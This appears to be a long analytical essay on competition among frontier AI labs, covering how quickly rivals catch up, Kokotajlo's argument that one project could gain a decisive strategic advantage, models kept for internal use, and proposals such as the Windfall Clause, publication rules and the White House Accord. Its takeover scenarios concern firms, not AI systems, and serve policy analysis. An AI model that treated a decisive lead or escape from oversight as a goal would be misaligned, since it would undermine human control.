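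Graylin sees "no moat and no loyalty" in Anthropic's rapid growth. He co-wrote a Stanford study of 51 successful AI deployments, which found that differences in results were explained by the organisation and never by the model. This suggests that another firm's model would often have done as well. But the study also traced 77 percent of the hardest problems to work such as managing change, improving data and redesigning processes. A company that has done this work with one supplier's model may be reluctant to repeat any of it with another's.

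Customers can also turn to *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. They report that Fireworks, which runs AI models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's developer interface handled at the end of March. Tokens from open models are cheap, so these volumes are a poor measure of revenue, but they show that many customers have an alternative.

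### How quickly rivals imitate a leader

Open-weight models also give a rough measure of how fast imitators catch up. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months on Epoch's index since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier analysis from October 2025. More recent figures vary with the model and the skill:

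- On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.
- In cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports.
- Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

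Published estimates of how far other models lag behind the leader may be too low, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 and gave 60 percent of the weight to tests with private test sets or hidden answers. The gap would have been wider without Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was counted as an open model although its developer had not yet published its weights.

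Some imitators use *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A firm earns revenue by answering customers' requests, but every answer can help an imitator, so the sales that pay for the race also make a lead harder to keep. Announcements help imitators too. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, argues that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power used to answer.

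Leading developers now hide their models' reasoning and try to block distillation, while the United States has tightened limits on Chinese firms' access to rented chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a forecast that the Chinese lag could grow to about nine months, up from three to six. However, several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation.

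Researchers also carry knowledge between firms when they change jobs. Meta rebuilt its AI group in 2025, partly with researchers hired from its rivals, and released Muse Spark in April 2026. By Epoch's scores, it almost exactly matched GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Meta also has enormous computing power, so its recovery can't be credited to hiring alone. But the recovery shows that a firm with enough money can get back to within a few months of the leader.

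### Models kept for internal use

A firm can make imitation harder by keeping its best model to itself and using it for research, which leaves rivals only older models to copy. OpenAI has such a model. Parekh reads its score from a chart of how well OpenAI's models predict text, where lower is better. GPT-6 Astra scores about 0.78, GPT-6.2 Astra, the best public model, about 0.76, and the unreleased model about 0.73. The gap between the unreleased model and GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore larger than the gap between the two public models. Each laboratory measures this score on its own data, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic or Google has an equally good model.

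Public rankings therefore compare what firms choose to sell. A firm that ties for first in public could be months ahead in private, or behind. But secrecy has drawbacks, as Anthropic found when it delayed Mythos, and it doesn't stop rivals from making the same discoveries.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A private model is most valuable if it can do much of the work of building the next one. In the scenario associated with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single project's AI improves itself so fast that no other project matters. Many people think gradual progress across many firms is more likely. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress is gradual, and put the chance at 30 percent or more.

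Kokotajlo started from a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. In the industrial era, he claimed, a power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At Christiano's forecast speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough.

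A project could build such a lead by using everyone else's published discoveries and keeping its own secret, so it would not need to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

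The argument is sensitive to the speed it assumes. In Kokotajlo's example, leaks and sales reduce the leader's advantage to six months. At 10 to 100 times the industrial pace, that equals 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of this range reaches the 30 years he relies on. (He gives 15 to 150 years, which would require an even faster pace.)

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains a more serious flaw that he found later. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a firm is 40 ideas ahead of a rival that gains 10 ideas a month, the rival is four months behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast but the lead stays at 40 ideas, the rival is only 12 days behind. To regain a four-month lead, the firm needs to be 400 ideas ahead. Getting there takes three years if it adds 10 more secret ideas a month than its rival, and one year if it adds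 30 more.

A lead in time therefore shrinks as progress speeds up, unless the leader produces much of that progress itself and keeps it secret. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with about 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A reply on LessWrong to Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that secrets will be easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because no human employee will know anything worth leaking. That is plausible for leaks by staff, but a firm that sells its models will still reveal something about them.

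Research also needs chips to test new ideas. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates progress after AI automates AI research. In the simulation, better software provides more research labour, but the computing power for experiments stays fixed. A firm with better software than its rival would in effect have more researchers, but no more chips.

Some signs suggest that progress has sped up, but they don't show that AI is the cause. The top score on Epoch's index rose at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. It then rose at about 22 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast, to the 174 that Parekh reports for November. Recalculations of the index could explain some of this speedup. OpenAI's own measure of text prediction improved about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years combined.

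Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. On that assumption, if software progress became 1.8 times as fast and the contribution of computing power stayed the same, overall progress would become 1.4 times as fast. But buying more chips could produce the same acceleration without AI systems helping with the research. Even if AI did cause the acceleration, every leading firm has models that can help with research, so the firms' order might not change.

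### What a four-month lag is worth

A lag of a few months can be a small disadvantage or a very large one, depending on how fast capability grows. If a rival is $L$ months behind and capability doubles every $D$ months, the leader's capability is $2^{L/D}$ times the rival's. The table shows this factor.

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
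| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |

A leader four months ahead is twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. But if the lag also falls to one month as progress speeds up, the leader remains twice as capable. Its relative advantage grows only if the lag shrinks proportionally less than the doubling time. Kokotajlo's correction is a reason to expect the lag to shrink, though better secrecy may prevent this.

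Forethought's model of economic growth shows how a fixed lag can become overwhelming. In that model, larger economies grow faster, so growth keeps accelerating. If nothing passes between two economies, both follow the same curve,

$$Y(t) = \frac{1}{k\,(T - t)}$$

where $k$ is a constant and $T$ is the date at which output would become infinite if the formula held that long. (In reality some physical limit would intervene first.) Suppose the leader's date is 24 months away and the follower's is 28. The follower is always four months behind. At first, the leader produces 1.17 times as much as the follower, but after 20 months it produces twice as much, and after 23 months five times as much.

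Short periods at the top of a ranking don't rule out a winner-take-all prize. If capability doubled every week, a seven-week lead would be a 128-fold advantage. The 17 changes of leader since 2023 also happened while people still directed most AI research, so they fit both the view that a decisive lead will come only after AI takes over that work and the view that it will never come. They are stronger evidence against a lasting lead from sales or customer loyalty, which should already have had an effect.

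It is also unclear how much power a lead of a given size would bring. A model that can complete tasks 16 times as long does not necessarily earn its owner 16 times as much money or enable its owner to dominate the world.

### How governments can end or extend a lead

Governments can weaken a leading firm directly. Graylin reports that in February 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" and moved defence work to OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's subscribers then switched to Anthropic in protest, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing, so the blacklisting did not settle the contest between the two firms.

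State support can also prolong a lead. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules because they want growth and fear foreign rivals. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but extreme, and it depends on how cheaply competitors can catch up with the best models.

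A single company would find it very hard to go from leading in AI to outproducing the rest of the world. Forethought calls this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion worth of such capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, as Forethought estimates for the period just after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion in that time. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible, because AI might improve greatly through better software before the build-up began.

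The government would have to stand aside while a company acquired industrial power that it could turn into military power. The company might prevent intervention by lobbying or by making the state dependent on its services. Other firms and countries could also join forces against it. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be harder to form than trade blocs, because progress in AI depends on a few talented people who work face to face. But several countries already coordinate export controls on chips to hold back a competitor.

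### Signs that leads have begun to widen

How long each model stays at the top of a ranking is a poor warning sign that one firm is pulling away. That firm may replace its own models every few weeks, which would shorten these times even as its lead grew. A more useful measure would be how long each firm takes to match its rivals' best scores, compared with the doubling time of capability. If rivals still needed 80 days to catch up while the doubling time fell from 120 days to 40, the leader's advantage in capability would grow from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 4.

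The same measurements would have to cover unreleased models. Outside evaluators could give every firm the same private tests and record when each firm's internal models first reached a given score. If one firm's internal lead grew from two months to four and then to six, while the public rankings stayed close, that would be strong evidence of a widening gap.

A laboratory could test whether AI research was the cause by giving similar research projects to randomly chosen teams, some with its newest model and some with the best model its rivals could use. If the newest model made research twice as fast and the rivals' model made it 1.9 times as fast, the leader would gain little on its rivals, even though its own research had doubled in speed. If the newest model made research five times as fast and the rivals' model only twice, the leader would complete two and a half years of its rivals'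 work in one year, unless they copied its results or developed a similar model first.

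## Ways to shrink the prize or weaken its pull

Governments and firms can try to slow the race without knowing whether any lead could become permanent. In the effort formula for equal firms, the prize affects effort only through the product $d\,qV$. A measure can therefore reduce the size of the prize ($V$), the belief that it exists ($q$) or the decisiveness of a small lead ($d$), or it can limit effort directly.

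The table applies each kind of measure to the earlier example, in which three firms share a revenue pool of $90 billion and see a five percent chance of a prize worth $3,600 billion. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and profits are what the firms expect.

| Measure | Effort of each firm | Expected profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 |
| The winner gives away half the prize | 40 | 20 |
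| Belief falls from 5 to 2.5 percent | 40 | 20 |
| Decisiveness falls from 1 to 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| A rule caps effort at 40 | 40 | 50 |

Each measure cuts effort by a third, but firms would prefer a cap on effort to a rule that makes the winner give away half the prize. Under that rule, each firm loses 30 billion in expected income and saves only 20 billion in effort. Under a cap, it saves the same 20 billion and keeps its chance at the whole prize. But each firm would be tempted to break the cap, because if its rivals each spent 40 billion, it would do best to spend 67 billion.

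Firms' belief in a permanent lead is probably the hardest of these to change on purpose. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, which could help if firms overestimate the chance of such a lead. Convincing only some firms might be enough. In the earlier two-firm example, total effort falls from 200 billion to 80 billion if one of the two believers becomes a sceptic. But honest information could also strengthen the belief, for instance if it showed that leads had begun to widen.

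### A promise to donate a windfall

The best-known proposal for reducing the size of the prize comes from O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*. A firm that signs the clause commits itself, long before it has any serious prospect of such profits, to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The donation rises with the firm's profit as a share of world output, much like an income tax:

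| Profit as a share of world output | Donation from each extra dollar of profit |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1 cent |
| 1% to 10% | 20 cents |
| Above 10% | 50 cents |

"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a firm that makes a profit of 5 trillion dollars in 2060, when world output is 268 trillion. Under the clause, the firm would donate 488 billion, about a tenth of its profit. It would owe nothing on the first 268 billion, so the clause hardly affects ordinary competition for customers.

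Giving away a tenth of the prize would slow the race only slightly. In the three-firm example, each firm's effort would fall from 60 to 56 billion. Under the proposed scale, the winner would never give away half the prize, because even a firm whose profit equalled world output would donate only 47 percent. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause to spread the benefits of AI while keeping signatories competitive with firms that had not signed.

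Signing would also have a low expected cost. For a firm with a one percent chance of earning the 5 trillion dollars in profits and donating 488 billion every year, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost today at about 650 million dollars. That is about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They argue that American company law would therefore allow directors to sign, since courts judge such a decision by its expected cost at the time. They compare it to the share options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time but later brought him more than 5 billion dollars.

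But a clause that costs a firm almost nothing in expectation barely changes its incentives. To reduce effort to 40 billion in the three-firm example, the clause has to take 30 billion of expected income from each firm, which directors would find harder to defend as ordinary corporate giving.

A tax on very large profits would reduce the prize in the same way, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might be better overall than the clause. But the clause needs only the firms' consent and can distribute money across borders. A national tax needs a political majority and may not reach a foreign competitor, though domestic firms cannot opt out of it.

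### When firms would sign

If only one of the three firms signs, pledging half the prize, it cuts its effort from 60 to 22 billion dollars and its rivals raise theirs to 66 billion. The signing firm's expected profit falls from 30 billion to less than 4 billion. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) therefore proposes that the clause should take effect only if every competitor has signed. Each firm then compares a race in which everyone has pledged with one in which nobody has.

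In the three-firm example, that comparison is between 20 and 30 billion dollars of expected profit, so firms that care only about their own money would refuse. Firms that also valued the good causes a little might agree. Expected donations come to 90 billion dollars, so a firm would break even if it valued each donated dollar at 11 cents. It gets this benefit whoever wins, so the donations give it no reason to race.

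If decisiveness is 1.5, the firms lose nothing by signing, even if they do not value the donations at all. Each expects a profit of 10 billion whether the firms compete for the whole prize, half of it or none of it, because they spend as much trying to win the prize as they expect to gain from it.

Bova and colleagues add the danger of a disaster, using an older race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. This model works like the race of Emery-Xu and colleagues in the case where the better performer always wins. So if the firms know each other's capability, the leader's safety again equals its lead divided by the hostility $\eta$.

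Suppose the winner donates a fraction $\tau$ of the prize, and each firm values a donated dollar at a fraction $g$ of a dollar it keeps. (Bova and colleagues work with $1-g$, which they call "donation enmity".) The firms then behave as if their hostility were

$$\eta' = \eta\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau+\tau g}$$

In the earlier case, the leader is 0.45 ahead and the hostility is 0.9, so the leader chooses a safety of only 0.5. If a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to the firms and the winner has to donate 62.5 percent of the prize, the hostility falls to 0.45 and the leader can be completely safe. It exchanges a 50 percent chance of the whole prize for a guaranteed benefit worth 75 percent of it. The leader would also prefer this clause to any other, since a larger donation would cost it more without making the technology any safer.

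Firms that sign before they know who is ahead may have to pledge the entire prize to guarantee full safety. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the race would otherwise be. The table applies Bova and colleagues' formula to cases where each firm's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Firms | Hostility | Chance of disaster without a clause | Lowest value of a donated dollar at which firms sign |
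|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 58 cents |
| 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 33 cents |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 29 cents |
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 7 cents |

Firms become more willing to give up the prize as the race becomes more dangerous. With five firms and a hostility of 0.5, meaning that each firm values a rival's victory half as much as its own, a firm would sign an agreement to donate the prize even if it valued the donations well below a rival's victory.

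These results probably overstate what a clause could achieve. The prize is the only reward in the model, so firms that pledge all of it have nothing left to race for. In the three-firm example, each firm would still spend $20 billion to win customers. The model also assumes that firms can't earn a windfall without risking a disaster, and that they know this. A firm confident that its own system is safe would see less reason to sign. Because every firm has to sign, a single foreign competitor or newcomer could prevent the clause from taking effect.

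### Whether the winner would pay

Bova and colleagues also find that firms usually would not abandon a clause once they learned who was ahead. A leader might want to donate less, but it would normally still prefer the original clause to none, because without one its rivals would push it into taking more risk. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can be completely safe without a clause.

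This result covers only the period before someone wins. Afterwards, the winner no longer needs its rivals' restraint and gains little by paying. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might even be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause alone probably cannot stop a firm that deliberately breaks its commitment.

If firms doubt that the winner would pay, the clause has less effect on the race from the start. Suppose all three firms have pledged half the prize, but each sees only a one-in-five chance that the winner will honour the pledge. The prize is then worth only a tenth less to them, and each spends 56 billion dollars instead of 40 billion.

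How reasonable these doubts are depends on the prize. Courts and tax authorities could probably make a company with a permanent monopoly on AI software pay, but they could not force a company that dominated the world to do so. The clause is therefore least reliable for the largest prizes, which also have the greatest effect on effort.

A company could bind itself early by giving an independent body legal control or a claim on future profits. OpenAI tried something similar by placing a capped-profit company under a nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but had to resign within days under pressure from Microsoft, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). OpenAI has since removed the cap, without needing decisive power, by turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with no limit on what investors can earn.

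### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

This promise is easier to believe than a windfall pledge in one respect, because OpenAI would have to keep it after falling behind, when it had no decisive power. But OpenAI would also decide whether the other project was safe enough and close enough. With several laboratories a few months apart, it could easily conclude that no rival met the conditions. Stopping has also become much more expensive, since OpenAI might now lose billions of dollars in sales.

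If one of the three firms in the example dropped out, the other two would each spend 67.5 billion dollars, and total effort would fall from 180 to 135 billion. Their expected profits would more than double, from 30 to 67.5 billion each. A rival would therefore have an extra reason to reach the trigger quickly, so the promise could speed up the early part of a race even as it eased competition at the end. If every firm but the leader stopped, the leader would have no competitors and could take its time.

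It is unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published in April 2026, does not repeat it and says only that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI "will no longer step aside", but the statement does not mention the Charter or withdraw anything in it, and the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise in June 2026. Given this uncertainty, a competitor would be unwise to count on the promise.

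### Publishing every discovery

Publishing research makes a lead matter less, because a laboratory cannot stay ahead with discoveries its rivals also have. Gan studies an idealized case in which every laboratory publishes all its capability findings at once, so all of them work from the same frontier. In his model, this slows the laboratories to the pace of the common rule. They devote 0.06 percent of their computing power to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 6 percent.

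Publication removes the contest for the prize because any discovery brings every laboratory's arrival forward by the same amount. It also removes the hazard externality. With three laboratories, extra research by one moves the shared frontier a third as far, and adds a third as much danger, as the same increase by all three. Each laboratory therefore faces the same trade-off between time and danger as the whole industry.

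Gan describes several ways in which real publication falls short of this:

- **Lags.** A laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime. By his formula, being three months ahead of two level rivals raises a laboratory's chance of the prize from 33 to 38 percent.
- **Private research.** A laboratory that keeps some findings to itself can still get ahead, especially if it uses everything its rivals publish, as in Kokotajlo's argument.
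- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach laboratories in other countries, whose responses Gan leaves out. Publication among domestic laboratories alone would require some way to keep foreign ones from reading it.

Even if laboratories published everything, the race might continue, because they could try to get ahead by testing less before releasing what they have all learned to build. Gan rules this out by fixing safety research at the same level for everyone. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, competitors take the greatest risks when they are equally capable, so making laboratories more equal could be dangerous if they can still cut back on safety.

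Publishing discoveries would also weaken the competition for customers, since no firm could sell a discovery its rivals lacked. Firms would then earn less from research, so they would have little reason to agree to publish. Helping customers switch between suppliers would be a milder way to make leads less decisive. If each month of head start counted half as much in Gan's model, the takeoff period would last 29 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

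### One laboratory slows down alone

A cautious laboratory can slow down without waiting for an agreement. Gan calculates what happens if one of the three laboratories in his model does this and the other two respond in their own interest. The fourth column below follows from his formulas. The last column compares the fall in risk with the fall if all three accepted the same limit.

| Research share of the cautious laboratory | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Cautious laboratory's chance of the prize | Part of the common rule's risk reduction |
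|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 33% | none |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 19% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 14% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 1% | 27% |

If the cautious laboratory almost stops its research, its rivals slow down from 50 to 35 percent, but they still finish in about 20 months, while the cautious laboratory takes 69. By Gan's payoff formula, the cautious laboratory ends up about a fifth worse off, even though it is less likely to suffer a catastrophe. Each rival ends up about twice as well off, because it is also safer and has one fewer serious competitor. Askell and colleagues list low exposure to such losses among the conditions that help firms cooperate, but a laboratory that slows down this much alone is highly exposed.

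### A common rule and the temptation to cheat

If all three laboratories accept the 0.06 percent limit, none of them falls behind the others. But they would not keep a voluntary pledge, because at that pace another month of delay adds far less safety than a racing laboratory would require to accept the delay.

A laboratory could also accept the rule publicly and break it secretly. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that a laboratory that doubled its research share, from 0.06 to 0.12 percent, would finish six months before the others and raise its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 44 percent. To catch it, inspectors would have to notice that it had moved six of every 10,000 chips to different work.

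A milder rule would be easier to verify. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best common research share is 7.7 percent. A laboratory that wanted to finish six months early would have to move another 11 percent of its chips into research, which would be much harder to hide.

The milder rule would also delay the benefits of AI by much less. It lowers the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, from 75 to 47 percent, with one year of delay. The strict rule adds another 39 months and lowers the probability by another 41 points, so each additional month reduces the risk by less than half as much as a month of the first year. Gan's model cannot be used to determine how long a delay is worthwhile for the public, because it includes only the laboratories' own interests. People who expect AI to cure diseases soon, or who think the danger is much smaller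 than 75 percent, will want a shorter delay.

Competition law is another obstacle, because the firms would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Gan notes that under an American law on joint research, the Department of Justice weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and of work on common standards. He thinks his model supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. The model does not prove that an exemption would be harmless, since it leaves out prices and demand. Customers would get more computing power for existing models but would wait longer for better ones. If a legislature imposed the limit, the firms would not need an agreement.

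### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the American government chose a much lighter approach. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment and to have an internal team check that these controls work. Gan adds that an external auditor and an independent board committee are the other two of the four layers of oversight.

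The accord has no rules on how fast the companies may develop AI and no penalties, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. The audits might lead companies to do more safety research or to do it better, but the laboratories in his model respond by going faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain when safety research becomes more productive. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still let each company choose its speed.

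This conclusion depends partly on where the resources for safety come from. In Gan's model, a laboratory that does more safety research uses chips that would otherwise serve customers, so it can keep developing just as fast. If the chips had to come from capability research, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a strict safety requirement would also slow the laboratory down. So would an auditor who could stop a dangerous training run, but the accord doesn't give auditors that power.

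The accord could still make a common rule easier to enforce later. An external auditor with access to a company's systems could also measure how much of its computing power goes into research. For now, the government has other priorities. According to Crowell & Moring, a new federal task force created in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, but its main purpose is to ensure that America continues to lead in AI.
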